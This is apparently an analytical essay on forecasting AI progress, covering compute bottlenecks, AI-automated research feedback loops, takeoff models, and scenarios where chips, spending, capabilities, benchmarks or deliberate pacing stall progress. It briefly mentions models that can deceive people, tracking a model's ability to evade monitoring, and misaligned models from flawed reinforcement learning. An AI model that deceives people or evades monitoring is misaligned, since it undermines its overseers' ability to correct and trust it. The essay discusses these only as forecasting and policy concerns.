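Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the dependence on scale matters less if companies measure progress often. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains another model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵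 FLOP. Matching that model with the old algorithms takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute.

On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. Davidson considers this kind of effect small, and it is small compared with the spread of published estimates. It could still be decisive if AI-driven progress were only just strong enough to sustain itself. Companies could settle the question by publishing the real numbers, as Davidson asks.

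### How well researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which research depends on people as well as experiments. They gave labour an exponent of 0.67 and compute 0.33, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and assumed that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because slower compute growth still directly slows the growth of training runs, and because staff numbers grow slowly.

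In a moderate slowdown, the role of labour hardly matters unless research work grows much faster than the number of staff, but it matters a great deal if compute stops growing. With the same numbers, if compute stopped growing after rising fourfold a year, total research work would have to grow about 28-fold every year to keep horizons on their old trend. If labour's exponent were one third instead, research work would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year.

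Even those figures rest on the assumption that labour can always make up for missing compute, though each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research output rises if compute for experiments stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
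|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |

If the elasticity is below one, even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, whereas compute is much less of an obstacle if it is above one. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two versions of the analysis gave conflicting results, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

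It is unclear whether experiments have to get larger as models do. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a fixed supply of chips allows as many experiments as before, but if only tests close to full size are informative, the same chips allow fewer experiments with each generation of models. A direct experiment would randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, but that would be expensive. As a cheap first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

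### When AI does the research

AI could increase the amount of research work much faster than hiring can. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if staff numbers and compute stopped growing. They follow a small improvement through three steps:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the ECI, so a threefold gain adds about seven.
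2. More capable models make research more productive, by some percentage for each ECI point.
3. More productive research leads to better algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that 1% more effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency.

The acceleration sustains itself if an initial 1% gain leads to at least another 1%, which requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. The best available estimate is about 9%, so a 1% gain leads to a further gain of only 0.56%. AI assistance would then amplify progress from other sources but couldn't replace them.

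The 9% figure is very rough. Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with the company's first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. This combines a survey about one model with the score of another. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

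By autumn, however, informal estimates from Anthropic's staff had reached about twelvefold. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed the 15% threshold if Anthropic's models had gained less than about seven ECI points in between, which is half a year of progress at the field's overall pace. Anthropic was moving faster than that, and informal estimates are poor evidence, so the threshold was probably still some way off. But the figure has been rising, and Lifland and colleagues also conclude that each ECI point has recently added more to research productivity than the one before.

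The third step may be weakening at the same time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve correspondingly faster for that effort to yield the same return.

AI also helps with some parts of research more than others, so it could speed up progress only briefly. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then mostly stopped finding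 them after spending a few thousand dollars.

Choosing which experiments to run matters more when compute is scarce. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But METR (2026) notes that only 4 of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

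In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's co-authors listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

#### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project built this kind of feedback into its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute rather than date, so slower growth in compute or staff delays each milestone, while automation brings it forward. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would slow progress before accounting for automation.

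In the model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs out of compute for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up progress with no extra compute if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The simulations range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to an acceleration that stops until more compute is available. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because companies might shift towards research that needs less compute. Both sets of odds account for a growing supply of chips, so they would presumably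 be lower if the supply stopped growing.

The project's forecasts have since changed considerably. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two of the forecasters cut their estimates of the current horizon doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. In August the team began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a compute slowdown after 2027 might come too late to prevent a software-only acceleration.

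METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler model of the same process with only eight parameters. According to METR, in February 2026 the model predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The difference of several years between the two forecasts is partly due to the later evidence from Anthropic, and they describe slightly different milestones. Still, the gap suggests that existing data do little to constrain such models.

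### If compute stopped growing

Even if only compute limits research, progress wouldn't stop immediately when compute stopped growing, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had. With *b* equal to one in the equation for algorithms, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year rather than by the same factor. If efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year before the halt, algorithms would be about 2.3 times as efficient after one year and 4.8 times after three. The table compares this with the other possibilities, starting from the seven-month trend.

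| What drives research | Time horizons after compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| Compute only | Double in about 3 years, then again after another 13 |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | Double about every 4 years |
| Compute and labour, with AI making total research work grow 4-fold a year | Double about every 17 months |
| AI assistance above the self-sustaining threshold | Grow faster and faster until something else limits research |

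The middle two rows use the labour exponent of 0.67 and an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is well below one, both would be close to the first row. If new algorithms only help larger training runs, even the first row is too optimistic.

The third row would also be hard to sustain, because automated researchers need chips too. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could get more work from these researchers only by making models cheaper to run or by taking compute away from customers and experiments. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute going to coding agents can't happen again, since the share must have started at no more than 1% and can't exceed 100%.

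Companies could still get one-time gains by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Raising that to 50% would allow runs five times as large and, at a slope of 0.45, roughly double the time horizon. It would also cut the compute for experiments by almost half, which would slow later improvements in algorithms.

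## What different kinds of stall would imply

Computing power is only one thing that could stall. Transistors could stop getting cheaper while budgets keep rising, models could stop improving while computing power keeps growing, or METR could run out of tasks. Developers and governments might also slow progress on purpose. Each case would have different early signs and change different forecasts.

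### If transistors stop getting cheaper

Transistors may already have stopped getting cheaper, since buyers of leading-edge chips probably pay more per transistor than they did one generation ago. The first clear sign in AI would be new chips whose prices rise as fast as their performance. Rents for older chips would also hold up, because newer ones would no longer undercut them.

If chips stopped delivering more performance per dollar, AI would keep improving through better algorithms and larger budgets, but at a much higher cost. Suppose a developer starts with a $1 billion cluster and wants four times as much computing power each year. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the cluster it needs three years later costs about $19 billion. If performance per dollar stays flat, that cluster costs $64 billion, which far fewer companies can pay.

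Smaller developers would also wait longer to reproduce the leaders' work. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, a developer needs 3.4 years to match a training run that now costs 100 times its budget. If only algorithms improved, it would need 4.5 years.

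Keeping old chips longer would make up for some of the loss. In a forecasting model from 2023, Epoch AI assumed that owners replace chips after about three years if performance grows 30% a year, but only after 12 years if it stops growing. A chip that lasts four times as long does four times as much work for its purchase price. But that gain comes slowly and only once, and many chips would probably fail before their twelfth year.

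A stall in Moore's law would barely change forecasts for the next two or three years, because spending drives most of the growth in compute. It would change forecasts for the 2030s more, since spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

### If spending stops growing

Orders would fall first. Cloud companies would cut their spending plans and memory makers would postpone factories, while data centres already under construction would keep opening for another year or two. After that, training runs would grow more slowly and researchers would have less compute for experiments than they had planned. If compute then grew only as fast as chips improved, horizons that now double every 3.6 months would double about once a year under the proportional model.

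Meanwhile, cheaper methods would bring existing abilities within reach of more developers. Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that followers catch up even if the leaders never stop spending more. They start from a scaling law for pretraining loss, in which *C* is effective compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. A leader and a follower both start with $1,000. The follower's budget never grows, while the leader's grows 3.6-fold a year, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The last two columns apply their formula:

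| Years | Leader's budget if it keeps growing, relative to the follower's | Gap in loss | Gap if the leader's budget stops growing after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader runs into diminishing returns before the follower does. A spending stall makes little difference.

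But the follower never catches up in effective compute. Even if the leader's budget stops growing after five years, it keeps a 580-fold advantage, and the follower needs 4.7 years to match any model the leader trains. If horizons grow with effective compute at the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, the leader's horizon stays about 17 times as long as the follower's. So the claim that followers catch up holds only if small differences in loss don't matter much.

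Gundlach and colleagues discuss several reasons why small differences in average loss between models might matter. The average can hide a large difference in a particular skill, such as arithmetic, which affects only a few words in ordinary text. On tasks with several steps, the leader's advantage lasts longer because the follower has to get every step right. In a contest such as cyberattack and defence, a slightly better model might win most of the time. Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for the argument, because it can teach models things that predicting human text doesn't require.

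Their evidence is also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. This is stronger evidence that good models are becoming cheap to use than that they are becoming cheap to train.

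Rivals could also catch up in a more ordinary way if the leader alone stopped increasing its spending. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would match it in under two years by increasing spending 3.6-fold a year. In a general slump, however, smaller companies would probably lose their funding first.

### How a miss followed by a stall changes a forecast

A stall in spending would change long-range forecasts most, because they assign more probability to years in which compute grows faster. These forecasts start with the effective compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. Nobody knows the amount, so forecasters spread their probability over many powers of ten and then estimate when developers will reach each one. The faster compute grows in a given year, the more of that range developers cross.

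Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy works this way. It bases its range on estimates such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the total computation done over evolution. Much of the probability falls in the years when she expected compute to grow fastest. According to a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, her best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050.

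A simplified example shows what happens if those years pass without transformative AI. Say the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 12 powers of ten, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Developers cross about half the range in five years. If they haven't succeeded by then, the median wait depends on what happens to growth:

| Growth of effective compute after year 5 | Median further wait |
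|---|---|
| 15 times a year | 2.6 years |
| 3 times a year (spending stalls) | 6.4 years |
| 1.5 times a year (chips stall too, and algorithms slow down) | 17 years |

The miss alone would have made the forecaster expect success fairly soon, since less of the range was left, but because of the stall, the forecaster expects it far in the future.

Epoch AI's 2023 model has the same shape. It gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, so the probability rises by about eight percentage points a year until 2030, 1.4 a year until 2050 and 0.1 a year after that. In the model, spending grows more slowly as it approaches a limit set by the size of the world economy. The median date was 2029, but 10% of outcomes came after 2084.

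The results also depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. With their numbers, Cotra's model gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar notes that some of those predictions already looked inaccurate in 2023. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

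All of this assumes that AI doesn't take over the research. If it does in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a later stall in spending might matter much less.

### If horizons flatten while compute keeps growing

The sign of this would be a series of models that kept failing the same long tasks, even though each was trained with much more compute than the last. That would be direct evidence against the assumed link between compute and ability. With a slope of 0.45, fivefold annual growth in training compute should double horizons every year even if algorithms don't improve. If horizons grew much more slowly than that for a year or two, it would mean the slope had fallen or the relationship no longer held.

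Outsiders would first have to check that the compute had been used to train the models. The world's stock of chips can grow quickly while training runs stay the same size, if developers use the new chips to serve customers or run experiments. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including those that advanced the frontier. xAI's Grok 4 used about five times that amount in 2025. Since much better models can come from smaller runs, the size of the largest known run is a poor basis for judging whether the link has failed.

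Models could still become cheaper, faster and more reliable on the tasks they can already do, but progress on longer tasks might require a new idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that more compute and data may not give models the judgement of a great researcher, and that overcoming this might require replacing the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but METR's published trend doesn't contradict it.

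Compute-based forecasts would lose much of their basis in this case. Forecasters would do better to widen their range of dates considerably than to add a fixed delay, because nobody can predict when someone will have the missing idea. Once someone had it, developers could immediately apply it to all the chips they had bought in the meantime. But investors probably wouldn't keep paying for larger clusters for long, so a flattening of this kind could also stall spending.

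### If only the measurement stops

Once AI systems have saturated a test, a flat score is not evidence that their abilities have stalled. METR has already seen the first signs of saturation, in confidence intervals with no useful upper limit and models that solve most of its hardest tasks. Other tests have already saturated. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published research results in the CORE-Bench test in 2024, and they saturated it 15 months later.

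The remaining failures help distinguish a real stall from a saturated test. In a real stall, new models would keep failing many well-designed tasks, whereas in a saturated test, most of the remaining failures would come from broken instructions or faulty scoring.

Adding longer tasks helps only for a while. Extending a suite from 30-hour tasks to tasks of one working month makes room to measure about two and a half more doublings, which would take about nine months at the recent pace.

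Saturation shouldn't move a forecaster's median date, but it should widen the range around it. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities were improving rapidly even as they became harder to measure. Forecasters can also use pretraining loss, which Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. However, loss doesn't capture anything models learn after pretraining, so it can't replace tests of what an agent can do.

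### If developers or governments slow progress on purpose

The first sign of a deliberate slowdown would be an announcement, and the difficulty would be checking that developers kept to it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check, but he doesn't propose halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

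Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to base their limits partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A limit on loss would catch gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. A METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers a limit on loss for this reason. US rules have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but most of this year's Claude models would fall below that line, based on McCandlish's figure.

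Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks, which the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes:

- Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.
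- Companies could cheat. A change in training might make the measured loss worse without making the model any less capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures would close some of the gaps, but they depend on tests that can saturate. Companies couldn't share a single limit on loss, because each measures loss on its own code. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan's post provides for outside checks, while OpenAI's essays don't.

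Another proposal would limit how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving AI capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in such figures to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases towards the limit but leaving companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety research.

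In the proportional model, a cut like this delays progress without permanently slowing it. If a company's compute supply grows fourfold a year, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% undoes about ten months of growth in research compute. Once the company has absorbed the cut, progress returns to its old rate, unless the permitted share keeps falling.

#### What would happen when a limit ended

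Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would find better ways to train models while a limit on training was in force. They would also keep buying chips to serve customers, and could switch many of those chips to training once the limit ended.

In the worst case, developers would hold back for two years while computing power still grew fourfold and algorithms still improved 3.5-fold each year. They would restart with nearly 200 times as much effective compute. At a slope of 0.45, the next model's horizon would be about 11 times as long. Everyone would have gained up to two years, but ability would then jump in one step, with no intermediate models in which to discover new problems.

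The real jump would probably be smaller. Researchers learn less when they can't test ideas at full scale, and companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. But Cotra and Denain measured a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, and if gw is right that it came mostly from accumulated improvements and chips, something similar may already have happened there. Raising a limit in many small steps would spread the jump over time.

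A fixed limit also lets followers, including companies that never agreed to it, catch up with the leaders. Until they catch up, the limit may protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. This is a good argument for outside enforcement, though not against slowing down.

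Forecasts would have to treat a deliberate slowdown as a separate political question, because past trends in chips or time horizons are almost no help in predicting whether governments will agree to one.

### Why economic effects could keep growing

The economic effects of AI could grow for years after its abilities stopped improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of those effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Companies have to find uses for the models, reorganize work around them and learn when to trust the results. If companies had adopted only a tenth of the worthwhile uses of today's models, raising that to half would multiply the benefits about fivefold without a better model.

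Anthropic also expects major changes even if AI abilities froze at today's level. In the first weeks of its security project, Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities. People now have to fix them, which is slower than finding them, and the backlog would take time to clear whether or not a better model came out.

Falling prices would make more uses worthwhile. In the slowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the price of a given level of AI performance falls ninefold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost about $1.10 in a year and 12 cents in two. Prices would probably fall more slowly during a long stall, because developers often make cheap models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones. The slowdown would probably be greater if chips also stopped getting cheaper.

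The effect on adoption also depends on what causes the stall. A slump in investment would leave businesses with less money to adopt AI, whereas a limit like Dean and Larsen's would free up chips for customers and could speed up adoption.

### What extra time would do for safety work

Extra time helps safety researchers only if they have something useful to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

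Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Studying today's models may not resolve it, because some problems could appear only in more capable models.

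A saturated test would provide no extra time, and people could waste time if they mistook it for a slowdown. A slump in spending would provide time but might also cut safety teams' budgets and computing power. If horizons flattened for lack of a new idea, the extra time could end without warning. A deliberate slowdown is the easiest to use well, because developers can decide in advance what they have to achieve before they continue.

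Time also lets dangerous abilities spread. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few organizations have the most capable models and can develop safeguards before everyone else catches up. If the leaders stopped advancing while cheaper methods kept spreading, researchers would have longer to study the same models, but many more people would have similar models, including some who wanted help designing biological weapons.
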